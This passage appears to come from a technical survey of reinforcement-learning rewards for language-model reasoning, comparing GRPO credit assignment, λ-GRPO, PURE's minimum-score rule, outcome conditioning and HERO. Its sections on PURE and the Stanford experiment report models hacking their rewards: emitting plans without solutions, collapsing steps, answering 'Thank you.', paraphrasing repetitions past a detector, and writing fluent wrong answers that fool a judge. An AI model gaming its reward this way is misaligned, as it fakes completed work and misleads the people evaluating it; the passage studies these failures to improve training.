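C's last step and all of D's steps also get −0.58. The slip in C now scores lower than the correct line before it, without a PRM. These averages are Monte Carlo estimates, which are computed from random samples. They work like Math-Shepherd's soft labels, except that they require no extra sampling because the group already contains the continuations.

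The proof assumes that every token counts equally in the update, whatever the length of its trajectory, and that the algorithm makes only one update per batch, so clipping never takes effect. Both conditions are common in practice. The result regroups the sum that GRPO already computes, so it adds no information beyond the outcomes.

It also matters only if trajectories share text. Sullivan and Koller checked this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They found partial overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six trajectories, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. This is a low bar, because a group passes if just two of its trajectories agree for one token longer than the rest. The share of text in overlapping beginnings rose sharply as training went on and the model's answers became more alike. Even so, two solutions that state the same step in different words get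 no shared value for it, and a value averaged over two or three trajectories is very noisy.

### A flaw in the hidden values

Sullivan and Koller also found that the total for a step grows with the number of trajectories that share it, which they consider a defect. Suppose D is replaced with a correct solution that takes another route: 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 dollars, minus 10 dollars for the broken eggs, makes 38. The group mean and standard deviation are now both 0.5. The line "6 × 4 = 24" still has an average outcome of 1/3, so its advantage is (0.33 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.33, and the three copies add up to −1. Training therefore makes this correct first step less likely, and with it the correct solution A.

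When the shared step has a positive advantage, the same multiplication makes the model even more likely to take a path it already takes often, so it explores other paths less.

Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of trajectories that share its step. The first step is still penalized, but it gets −0.33 in total instead of −1. The original weighting isn't plainly a mistake, because this family of algorithms estimates the effect on average reward by counting a step as often as the model samples it. The case for λ-GRPO therefore depends on whether it works better.

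λ-GRPO clearly outperformed ordinary GRPO in a toy test where GPT-2-small, a very small language model, chose left or right four times. One path earned a reward of 1, the others with the same first move earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. Over the last 50 training steps, the model trained with ordinary GRPO never took the best path in any of five runs, although it had found that path earlier. With λ-GRPO, the model took it 75% of the time on average.

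The results on real problems are less clear. These are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Penalty for drifting from the reference model | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | None | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.04 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | None | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
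| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

The largest gain is over a GRPO run that left the model worse than before training, which exaggerates λ-GRPO's advantage. The Qwen scores on AIME also have margins of error of about nine points either way. Still, λ-GRPO reached its best validation accuracy in fewer than half as many steps as GRPO on average, and computing the correction added only about ten seconds to a training run. If step-level credit takes so little extra computation, a learned PRM has to provide more than that credit to be worth training.

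### A setting where process rewards did not help

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* that they tried many process rewards and none worked. They built two sets of puzzles. In GraphLA, the model must work out a dish's price from a chain of statements comparing menu prices. In GraphLI, it must decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. About half the problems in each set are unanswerable because a needed premise is missing or altered, and the right response is then "Unknown" or "No".

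They split the reasoning into steps at sentence ends, line breaks or explicit step tags. Some versions gave the outcome reward only to the tokens of the final answer and a separate process reward to the reasoning. Others gave the reasoning a weighted mix of the two rewards. The process scores came from a language-model judge, from rules that checked the intermediate values, or from heuristics based on the model's uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful learning signal on either dataset with any of three Qwen models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

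The rule-based version's failure is the most interesting because poor judging can't easily explain it. A program that compares intermediate prices with known values is much harder to fool than a learned judge. Liu, Dhole and colleagues found it extremely hard to design a suitable reward for each step, and found that any plausible reward was specific to its task.

However, the paper describes all this in a short appendix without accuracy figures, mixing weights or training curves, so a reader can't tell whether the process rewards did nothing, made training unstable or were badly tuned. The result suggests that combining the two rewards doesn't automatically help, but it can't rule out any particular design.

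### Where outcome rewards fall short

The same experiments also provide evidence against outcome-only training. On GraphLA, training with GRPO and no process rewards led all three models to answer "Unknown" every time. That answer was correct only on the unanswerable problems, so their accuracy was 50%.

A model that always answers "Unknown" would get stuck because its groups of answers are all correct on unanswerable problems and all wrong on the others, so no group gives a training signal. The hidden step values don't help either, since every beginning of an answer in an all-wrong group has the same average outcome of zero.

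R1-Zero had a much easier start, with an initial accuracy of 15.6% on AIME. On a problem that a model solves 15.6% of the time, only about 7% of groups of 16 answers are all wrong. The method that worked for this 671-billion-parameter model may therefore fail for a small model on the same problems, or for a large one on harder problems.

A process reward is not the only possible remedy. Liu, Dhole and colleagues tried training on easier problems first. They also developed a method called ANCHOR, which adds a known correct solution to every group so that there is always something to learn from. Accuracy on GraphLA was as follows:

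| Model | GRPO | Easier problems first | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 50.0% | 94.1% | 65.7% |

Both remedies have requirements that may be hard to meet. ANCHOR needs a complete written solution to every problem, which was available here because a program generated the puzzles. Starting with easier problems works only if they are easy enough. The 3-billion-parameter model failed completely when its first set had eight unknown prices instead of five.

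Some tasks, such as writing, have no reliable verifier. For these, *DeepSeek-R1* describes using human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and calls scaling beyond that an open challenge.

Outcome rewards also reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which is easy on GraphLI because random guesses are right about half the time.

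## PURE: crediting a solution by its worst step

Leaving out the PRM avoids its errors but also gives up its information about failed attempts. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that PRMs can work as training rewards and that the main problem is how algorithms add up their scores. Algorithms usually credit a step with the sum of future rewards, often giving later ones less weight, which encourages a model to write more of the kinds of steps that score well. Their method, PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning), uses the lowest of those rewards instead of the sum.

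PURE's idea comes from how people use PRMs to choose among finished solutions. They usually rank a solution by its lowest step score, because one bad step can ruin it, but training adds the scores up. PURE uses the lowest score for both ranking and training. In an earlier write-up of the method, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they didn't use the product of the scores, another common way to rank solutions, because it can't handle negative scores and shrinks towards zero in long solutions.

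### The minimum rule

Let r_1, …, r_n be the step scores and let step w have the lowest one. Without discounting, the usual credit for step t is

G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_n.

PURE replaces it with

G_t = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

The steps before the worst one share its score because they led up to it. The steps after it get zero because they didn't affect the minimum. For a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the two rules give:

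| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under the sum, adding two padding steps at the end, each scored 0.9, raises the first step's credit from 2.8 to 4.6. The bad third step's credit also rises, from 1.0 to 2.8, just because of what follows it. Under the minimum, the first three steps still get 0.2 and the padding gets no credit.

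Standard training code expects to add rewards up, so PURE changes the scores before the code sees them:

r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T).

The fraction is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Lower scores get larger weights, and the temperature T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. At T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the third step gets 99.6% of the weight. The four transformed scores add up to 0.203, close to the true minimum of 0.2, and padding raises the total only to 0.204. At T = 1, the total would be 0.60 and padding would raise it to 0.69, so a high temperature brings back much of the problem.

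In the table, the bad third step gets more credit than the good fourth one because all the scores are positive. The PRM in PURE gives scores from −1 to 1, with negative scores for steps it classifies as wrong. On that scale, the example's scores become 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.6, and the credits are −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. This penalizes the error and the steps leading to it, but not the last step.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a more exact way to optimise a minimum. It shows that such objectives can become ordinary sums if the algorithm tracks the necessary information about past rewards. For a minimum, it needs only the lowest score so far, and each step can then earn the change it makes to that score. In the example, the rewards would be 0.9, 0, −0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.2, and the entire penalty falls on the step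 with the error. PURE does not track the lowest score, which makes it easy to add to existing code.

### Planning without solving

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a solution from one of their training runs. The task is to rotate one complex number around another by 45 degrees. The first three of the solution's nine steps set up the problem, and the other six solve it.

Under the sum rule, the first three steps get advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. All six solving steps get negative advantages, including one that the PRM scored at 0.90, because low scores follow it. Training on these advantages would teach the model to write a plan and stop. Under the minimum rule, here with T = 1, all nine steps get negative advantages. The largest penalty, −0.32, falls on the first step that the PRM judged wrong.

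But the solution is correct. Relative to the centre of rotation, 2 − 3i, the number is √2 − 3√2i. Turning it by 45 degrees gives 4 − 2i, and adding the centre back gives 6 − 5i, which matches the solution's answer, so a verifier would have rewarded it. The example still shows how the two rules distribute credit, but it also shows a limitation of using the minimum, since a single mistaken low score can penalise an entire correct solution.

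### What happened in training

The experiments used three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and about 8,000 of the harder MATH training problems. Cheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. When picking from 1,024 attempts per problem, the PRM chose a correct solution on 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

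The training algorithm was RLOO, which compares each trajectory with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. Each group had eight trajectories. There were three reward settings:

- **PRM only:** process scores on every problem, with no correct answers.
- **Verifier only:** an outcome reward on every problem.
- **Both:** process scores on every problem, plus the verifier reward on a random tenth of them, about 800 problems.

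These are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks, all with the minimum rule where a PRM was involved:

| Base model | Before training | PRM only | Verifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

*Stop Summation* reports an average of 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the PRM only, but the model's five benchmark scores average 48.3%. The PRM therefore tied with the verifier on that model rather than beating it by a point.

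The 53.3% should also be treated with some caution, because most of the combined model's lead comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems. It scored 82.5% there and the other two models scored 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, its average lead over the verifier-only model was about 0.6 points. The scores also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which tends to inflate them. Still, the combined reward had the highest average on all three base models, while using a tenth as many correct answers as the verifier alone.

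The difference between the two credit rules is much larger. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum collapsed at about step 25, whether the reward came from the PRM alone or also from verified answers. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum, training was stable for over 200 steps in both cases. Because only the credit rule changed, this is strong evidence that the sum caused the early collapse.

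With process scores, the model also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as with the verifier alone in about 30% as many training steps. Each training step takes more compute, though, because the PRM has to score every solution.

The minimum also did better in a separate test on medical questions. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with rewards from a medical PRM, without using correct answers, and compared the minimum step score with the mean. With the minimum, accuracy on a five-option exam set rose 8.5 points above the untrained model's. With the mean, it ended 0.9 points below, even though the reward came close to its maximum of 1.0. The reward based on the minimum levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75.

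### How models still exploited the PRM

The PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B lasted until step 270, after which its process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their PRM-only experiments and call it inevitable when the PRM is the only source of reward. They describe three kinds of reward hacking, and the minimum rule fixes only the first.

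Summing the step rewards encourages a model to plan without solving. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one model wrote seven steps about which identities to use. In the last step it said it would add everything up, but it never calculated a value.

**One giant step.** The model learned to write its whole solution as one step because of the baseline, which is the amount the algorithm subtracts from the credit to get an advantage. One version subtracted the other trajectories' average reward per step once for every remaining step. If that average is 0.05 and two solutions each have a total process reward of 0.2, the first step of a four-step solution gets an advantage of 0.2 − 4 × 0.05 = 0, while a one-step solution gets 0.15. The PRM recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped writing blank lines. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating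 the baseline per token.

The model can also skip the reasoning steps entirely and answer "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Like the one-sentence answers in the AIME experiment, such replies contain no error. The PRM also reads from left to right, so its scores don't depend on whether more text follows. The PRM-only runs most often ended in this kind of hacking.

Gadetsky and colleagues found a more sensible-looking version of this failure when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with their unlabelled PRM and PURE's credit rule. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, the model correctly split the equation into two cases, then stopped. The PRM gave such openings scores of 0.94 to 0.99.

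Taking the minimum can't prevent any of this. An extra step can lower the score but never raise it, so a short, safe response has an advantage over a full solution to a hard problem. Fan and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by giving zero reward to any response without a readable answer, but their rule doesn't require the answer to be correct.

### One verified answer in ten

Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems let Qwen2.5-Math-7B train stably for all 500 steps. In a batch of 64 problems, only about six would have had verified answers. On those six, an empty reply scored below any correct solution in its group. The same model writes every response, so discouraging empty replies on these problems probably discouraged them on the others too.

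This only works while some attempts still succeed. If all eight replies to a problem are empty, the group provides no learning signal. A few verified answers can therefore help prevent a collapse but can do little to reverse one.

The exact share matters less than the headline result suggests. *Logs of PURE*, the team's published training records, gives results for other amounts of verified data on the same 8,000 problems:

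| Problems with verified answers | Average accuracy | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| 800 | 53.3% | 46.0% |
| 8,000 | 50.9% | 45.6% |

Without AMC23, 800 and 8,000 verified answers give nearly the same result. Verifying one answer in ten was enough in this experiment, but there is no good reason to think that is the best proportion.

In the same records, training with the sum was also stable when all 8,000 problems had verified answers, and it reached 51.2%, slightly above the minimum's 50.9%. This weakens the case against the sum, since the minimum isn't strictly necessary when enough problems have verified answers. VeriGate, a later method, still uses a sum. Gao and colleagues' training collapsed even with a verifier on every problem, possibly because their step scores were never negative, whereas the PRM in PURE could subtract reward for a bad step.

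The success with 800 answers also depended on the PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues trained models with PURE's code, using three random seeds for each setting. With their labelled PRM, hacking occurred on all three base models even when a tenth of the problems had verified answers. The models eventually wrote empty or very short replies, which that PRM scored at about 0.65. In one run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, hacking began earlier with verified answers than without them. Training with their unlabelled PRM remained stable on both Qwen2.5-Math models when they added the verifier.

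They then trained another PRM with ordinary supervision on step labels from the unlabelled PRM. The empty replies disappeared, but Qwen2.5-7B now hacked the reward by putting its whole solution into one step. This suggests that the pattern of labels largely determines which exploit a model finds. All these runs weighted the verifier and PRM rewards equally, and Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that different weights or more verified answers might have helped.

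A verifier can also reward the wrong behaviour. In another run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and kept the verified answers. At step 361, the model began producing long, highly repetitive solutions that the verifier accepted because the final answers were right. Training collapsed within five updates. Using a repetition detector to give these solutions a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the detector missed.

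## A Stanford experiment: weighted mixing against outcome conditioning

PURE trained on many problems without verified answers, where wrong solutions could still receive process reward. When a verifier covers every problem, a developer can choose whether wrong solutions should get any. Weighted mixing adds process and outcome rewards on every trajectory. Outcome conditioning, also called a hard gate, gives process reward only when the final answer is correct.

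Three Stanford students compared the two rules in a course project. Its cover gives the year as 2025, but it cites papers from 2026. The experiment was too small for its accuracy figures to settle much. However, the rules are simple enough to compare on paper, and the difference between them depends heavily on a setting that the students probably chose to save computing power.

### One set of step scores, three rewards

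The students trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They passed the last five reasoning steps of each solution to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that served as the judge. It gave every step two scores:

- **Correctness (c)** is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much the step contributes to a correct solution.
- **Calibration (k)** is −0.2, 0 or 0.1. It rewards justified certainty and penalises confident mistakes.

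The dense reward P is the average of c + k over these steps, with the last step counted twice. It can range from −0.2 to 1.1. A simpler version leaves out k.

If O is the outcome reward (1 or 0) and w is the weight on process reward, the two hybrid rules are:

mixed reward = w × P + (1 − w) × O

conditioned reward = w × P × O + (1 − w) × O

The students used w = 0.5. Here are the results for the egg problem, with made-up step scores:

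| Solution | c + k for each step | Dense | Mixed | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (36 dollars) | 1.1, −0.2, 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Correct (38 dollars) | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The two rules treat the correct solution identically. They differ only in whether the wrong one gets 0.24 or nothing.

Because the judge scores only the last five steps, an early mistake in a long solution can go without a direct penalty. If the later steps follow from the mistake, the solution might still score well. The students also subtracted 0.3 from the hybrid reward for solutions longer than 900 words.

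### Accuracy on easy and hard problems

The students tested the rewards on GSM8K and on levels 4 and 5 of MATH, its two hardest levels, but did not run every reward on both:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 74% | 52% |
| Dense only | 65% | not run |
| Dense only, without calibration | 58% | not run |
| Mixed | 81% | 50% |
| Conditioned | not run | 59% |

Mixing scored best on the easier problems, but on the harder ones conditioning scored best and mixing fell slightly below the outcome reward. The students' explanation is that a judge is easier to mislead on hard problems, where every step can look reasonable in a solution that fails overall.

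They report that dense-only training often produced long, fluent solutions that scored well despite wrong answers. This run also earned higher rewards than the outcome-only run while reaching lower accuracy, but that is weak evidence of reward hacking because the two rewards use different scales. It would be more convincing if the dense reward had risen while accuracy fell within the same run. The results also omit the model's accuracy before training, so the 65% could mean that dense training hurt accuracy or just that it helped less.

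### When mixing ranks a wrong answer first

An obvious worry about mixing is that a well-written wrong answer could earn more than a correct one. A wrong solution earns w × P_wrong, and a correct one earns w × P_correct + (1 − w). The wrong one comes out ahead when

P_wrong − P_correct > (1 − w) / w.

| Process weight w | Gap needed for a reversal |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
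| 0.9 | 0.11 |

The largest possible gap on the students' scale is 1.3, so a reversal is impossible if w is below about 0.43. At their weight of 0.5, a reversal requires a gap above 1, so the wrong solution would need a process score above 0.8 and the correct one a score below 0.1. This should be rare unless the judge is very poor.

The length penalty makes reversals easier. If a correct solution runs past 900 words and loses 0.3, a shorter wrong one needs a process score only 0.4 higher to overtake it. Under conditioning, the correct solution would still get the higher reward, because even with the lowest process score and the penalty it gets 0.1, while the wrong one gets 0.

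Reversals therefore can't explain much of the difference between the rules. But mixing can reinforce a wrong solution even if it doesn't beat a correct one, as long as its reward is above its group's average. Suppose a group of four has one correct solution, scored 1.1 by the judge, and three wrong ones scored 0.9, 0.475 and 0.2. Mixing gives them advantages of +1.63, −0.03, −0.61 and −0.99. The most persuasive wrong solution gets almost no penalty, and a score of 0.95 would have made its advantage positive. With conditioning, all three wrong solutions get −0.58.

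### What changes with two solutions per prompt

The students sampled only two solutions per prompt. They did not analyse how this affects the two rules, so the following calculation is this report's own. It assumes that training divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a public implementation, also does this by default, but users can switch it off.

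When a group has only two responses, GRPO gives any unequal rewards advantages of +1 and −1, however small the difference between them. This is because each reward is half the difference away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the difference.

Two papers describe the same effect for other rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) get ±0.7071 instead of ±1 because they use the other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) call the two-solution version "a flawed normalization". *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, assumes at least three outputs per group to avoid the effect.

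Training with groups of two solutions can be enough when the only reward is a verifier's 1 or 0. Wu and colleagues found that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 while using an eighth as many solutions. Here, the two rewards differ only if one answer is right and the other wrong, so a full-size update is appropriate when they do. They leave continuous rewards to future work.

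A judge's scores are much finer. If two wrong solutions have five scored steps each, and the judge gives one of them an extra 0.1 for calibration on one early step, their dense rewards differ by 0.017 and their mixed rewards by 0.008. The update is still as large as it would be for a right answer against a wrong one.

If the model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, the possible pairs are:

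| Pair | Probability | Outcome only | Mixed | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | (1 − p)² | no update | judge's scores decide | no update |
| One right, one wrong | 2p(1 − p) | right answer wins | right answer wins | right answer wins |
| Both right | p² | no update | judge's scores decide | judge's scores decide |

This ignores the length penalty, ties between process scores and the rare reversals under mixing. With those set aside, process scores have no effect at all on a pair with one right and one wrong answer. Mixing and conditioning differ only when both answers are wrong, and this happens more often on harder problems:

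| Chance of solving the problem | Both wrong | One of each | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.52 | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| 0.74 | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0.3% | 9.5% | 90% |

The middle rows use the accuracies of the students' outcome-only models. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes pairs of wrong answers more common than these averages imply. In the extreme case, a model with 52% accuracy always solves 52% of the problems and never solves the rest, so both answers are wrong in 48% of its pairs. The true share of such pairs is probably between 23% and 48% for MATH and between 7% and 26% for GSM8K.

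Under mixing, a wrong solution can then gain on average. Let q be the share of the model's other wrong solutions to the same problem that score lower with the judge. Its average advantage is

(1 − p)(2q − 1) − p.

The first term covers comparisons with other wrong solutions, and the last is the penalty when the other solution is correct. The total can't be positive when p is 0.5 or above. When p is 0.2, the total is positive whenever q exceeds 0.625, so training would reinforce the top three-eighths of wrong solutions. Under conditioning, every wrong solution has an average advantage of −p.

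This fits the students' results, where mixing did well on GSM8K and poorly on hard MATH problems. Updates from two wrong answers could still help if a good judge favoured an almost correct attempt over nonsense, but conditioning gives up that possibility. At p = 0.05, about 90% of pairs contain two wrong answers, so with conditioning the model would learn nothing from most attempts at the hardest problems.

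Conditioning also leaves the judge in charge of pairs of correct answers. If s is the share of other correct solutions that score lower than a given one, its average advantage under either hybrid rule is

1 − 2p(1 − s).

At p = 0.74, this is negative when s is below about 0.32. Training would therefore make the lowest-scoring third of correct solutions less likely on average. Ties would weaken this effect, since many good GSM8K solutions might get the maximum score. But conditioning still lets a model learn whatever style the judge scores highly, including padding with easy steps, as long as the answer is right.

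Larger groups would shrink the difference between the two rules. At p = 0.52, all eight solutions in a group would be wrong only 0.3% of the time, compared with 23% for groups of two. The students' use of groups of two may therefore have exaggerated the advantage of conditioning. Repeating the MATH comparison with groups of eight would test this. Another test would be to run conditioning on GSM8K, where it should do about as well as mixing if this analysis is right.

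Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, would not solve the problem. In a pair of wrong answers, unequal process scores would still become +1 and −1, however close they were. And at equal weights, a right answer with a slightly lower process score than the wrong answer in its pair would get no advantage over it, because the two normalised rewards would cancel.

### How much weight the accuracy figures can bear

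The GSM8K test used only 100 problems, so 81% against 74% is a difference of seven problems. The standard error of that difference is about 5.9 points, so the gap is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The seven-point drop from leaving out the calibration score is no more reliable, though the students conclude from it that calibration helps. Comparing the models' results problem by problem would be more precise, but the students report only totals.

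The 16-point gap between mixing and dense-only training is more reliable, at about 2.6 standard errors. It supports the weaker conclusion that adding the outcome reward helps a lot compared with using this judge alone.

The students don't give the size of the MATH test. If it also had 100 problems, conditioning would lead mixing by about 1.3 standard errors and the outcome reward by about 1.0. These estimates account only for variation from the choice of test problems. Differences between training runs would add to it, especially with runs of just 100 to 200 steps.

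The outcome-only baseline also looks weak. It scored 74% on GSM8K, 18 points below the 92% reported elsewhere for the same model after GRPO. That gap is more than twice the claimed gain from mixing. It could come from how the test extracted answers or how the students compressed the model to save memory. If the baseline lost points because it formatted answers badly, a hybrid reward might have raised accuracy by improving the format without improving the reasoning.

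The experiment is therefore best read as a reason to run a larger one. Other work has tested always-on mixing alongside PROGRS and VeriGate, which use process scores on failed attempts. ReCode applies the hard gate to code generation.

Liu, Dong and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of weighting and conditioning, but with a reward for brevity rather than step quality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is easier than answering correctly, and in a similar run on a smaller model, accuracy fell at first while the model learned to shorten its answers. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

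They then paid the length reward only for correct answers. The effect on accuracy depended on the algorithm:

| Training | Length reward on every answer | Length reward on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, average of five benchmarks | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, average of five benchmarks | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| GRPO, AIME answers over the limit | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, AIME answers over the limit | 0.2% | 12.3% |

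Conditioning improved average accuracy only with GDPO, and in both cases the model exceeded the length limit more often. A program counted the tokens, so the model had no judge to exploit. The result shows that a hard gate can stop an easy reward from crowding out a difficult one, which is a different benefit from protecting against bad scores.

### HERO: separate ranges for right and wrong answers

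Mixing lets a high process score make up for a wrong answer, while conditioning discards all information about wrong answers. HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) avoids both problems. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues developed it at Meta and presented it at ICLR in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2026). Its reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, scores whole responses rather than individual steps, so HERO is evidence about how to combine a learned score with a verifier, but not about process rewards themselves.

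For each group, HERO first separates the answers that the verifier accepts from those it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the reward-model scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If z is the rescaled score, the reward is

- −α + 2α × z for a rejected answer
- (1 − β) + 2β × z for an accepted answer.

With α = β = 0.05, as in the main experiment on easily checked problems, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the accepted answer in a group has a raw score of 3, and three rejected answers have scores of 5, 1 and −1. Equal-weight mixing of the raw scores would give the highest-scoring rejected answer 2.5 and the accepted one 2.0. HERO gives them 0.05 and 0.95. A rejected answer can't earn more than an accepted one as long as α + β is less than 1.

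HERO also gives more weight to prompts whose responses vary widely in reward-model score, because Tao and colleagues take this variation to mean there is more to learn. Their formula applies the weight to the reward, but dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel it. To have any effect, the weight would have to be applied to the advantage.

The Stanford researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 2,000 problems that were either all easy to verify, all hard to verify, or an even mixture of the two. Answers to the hard-to-verify problems can be written in many forms, so a program often fails to match a correct answer to the reference. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, and the second is the average on two benchmarks graded by GPT-4o.

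| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixture | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every case, and also on a second base model, OctoThinker-8B. The reward-model-only baseline's scores on all four easily checked benchmarks are the same after hard-to-verify training as after mixed training, which looks like a copying error.

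When the Qwen model was trained on easily checked problems, HERO's largest lead over the verifier alone was on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems, where it scored 73.2% against 61.0%. That lead is about 2.9 standard errors, which is much stronger evidence than the Stanford comparison, although the standard error doesn't account for differences between training runs.

Tao and colleagues also tried ordinary weighted mixing:

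| Reward | Easily checked benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Mixed, 10% verifier | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Mixed, 50% verifier | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Mixed, 90% verifier | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

They argue that mixing destabilises training, but at equal weights its final scores were about as good as those from the verifier alone. Oddly, the version closest to verifier-only training did worst on the easily checked benchmarks, which suggests that differences of two points may be noise.

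A weight of 0.5 may also have had a different effect in Tao and colleagues' work than in the Stanford experiment. The reversal threshold is still a gap of 1, but they tested AceMath scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7 as cut-offs for calling an answer correct. If they mixed the scores without rescaling them, gaps larger than 1 would be common.

### Are rejected answers worth ranking?

HERO's ablation bears directly on outcome conditioning, because one version used reward-model scores only among accepted answers. This has the same structure as a hard gate:

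| Answers ranked by the reward model | Easily checked benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Accepted only | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| Rejected only | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Both | 62.0% | 73.2% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that ranking rejected answers matters more than ranking accepted ones, but the difference on HardVerify-Math is only eight problems, well within the margin of error. A better comparison is ranking both against ranking accepted answers only. Ranking both gains 20 problems, or about 1.9 standard errors. If that gain holds up, a hard gate discards useful information, at least with this reward model.

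Some of that information may come from correct answers that the verifier rejected. In a test on 750 responses to HardVerify-Math problems, the best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but missed nearly a third of the correct ones. With a cut-off of 1, AceMath accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. The checker probably missed correct answers less often in the ablation, though, because Tao and colleagues chose the training problems from those where it had accepted a generated answer.

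It is harder to tell how well the reward model ranks answers that really are wrong. In one training step, it scored a correct answer above a wrong one from the same group 79% of the time on average, but its ranking was close to random in about one group in seven. This test only compares correct answers with wrong ones, whereas HERO also requires the model to rank wrong answers against each other.

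If training divides rewards by their group's standard deviation, the narrow ranges limit the reward model's influence only in groups with both accepted and wrong answers. When every answer is wrong, the rewards all fall between −0.05 and 0.05, but dividing by their standard deviation cancels α. The group then gets a full-size update based entirely on the reward model, as in the two-solution case.

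That could be dangerous, because the reward model is easy to exploit when used alone. When Tao and colleagues trained with only the reward model on hard-to-verify problems, its average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to nearly zero by step 150. HERO still reached 80.0% on MATH-500 after training on such problems. That may be because groups with an accepted answer provided enough correction, much as a small share of verified answers stabilised some PURE runs.

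HERO requires running both a verifier and a reward model on every response. The best range depends on the data, with 0.05 working best for easily checked problems and 0.1 working better for the mixture. A 72-billion-parameter reward model did not clearly improve on the 7-billion-parameter one. All the experiments were in mathematics, and Tao and colleagues leave step-level scores to future work.

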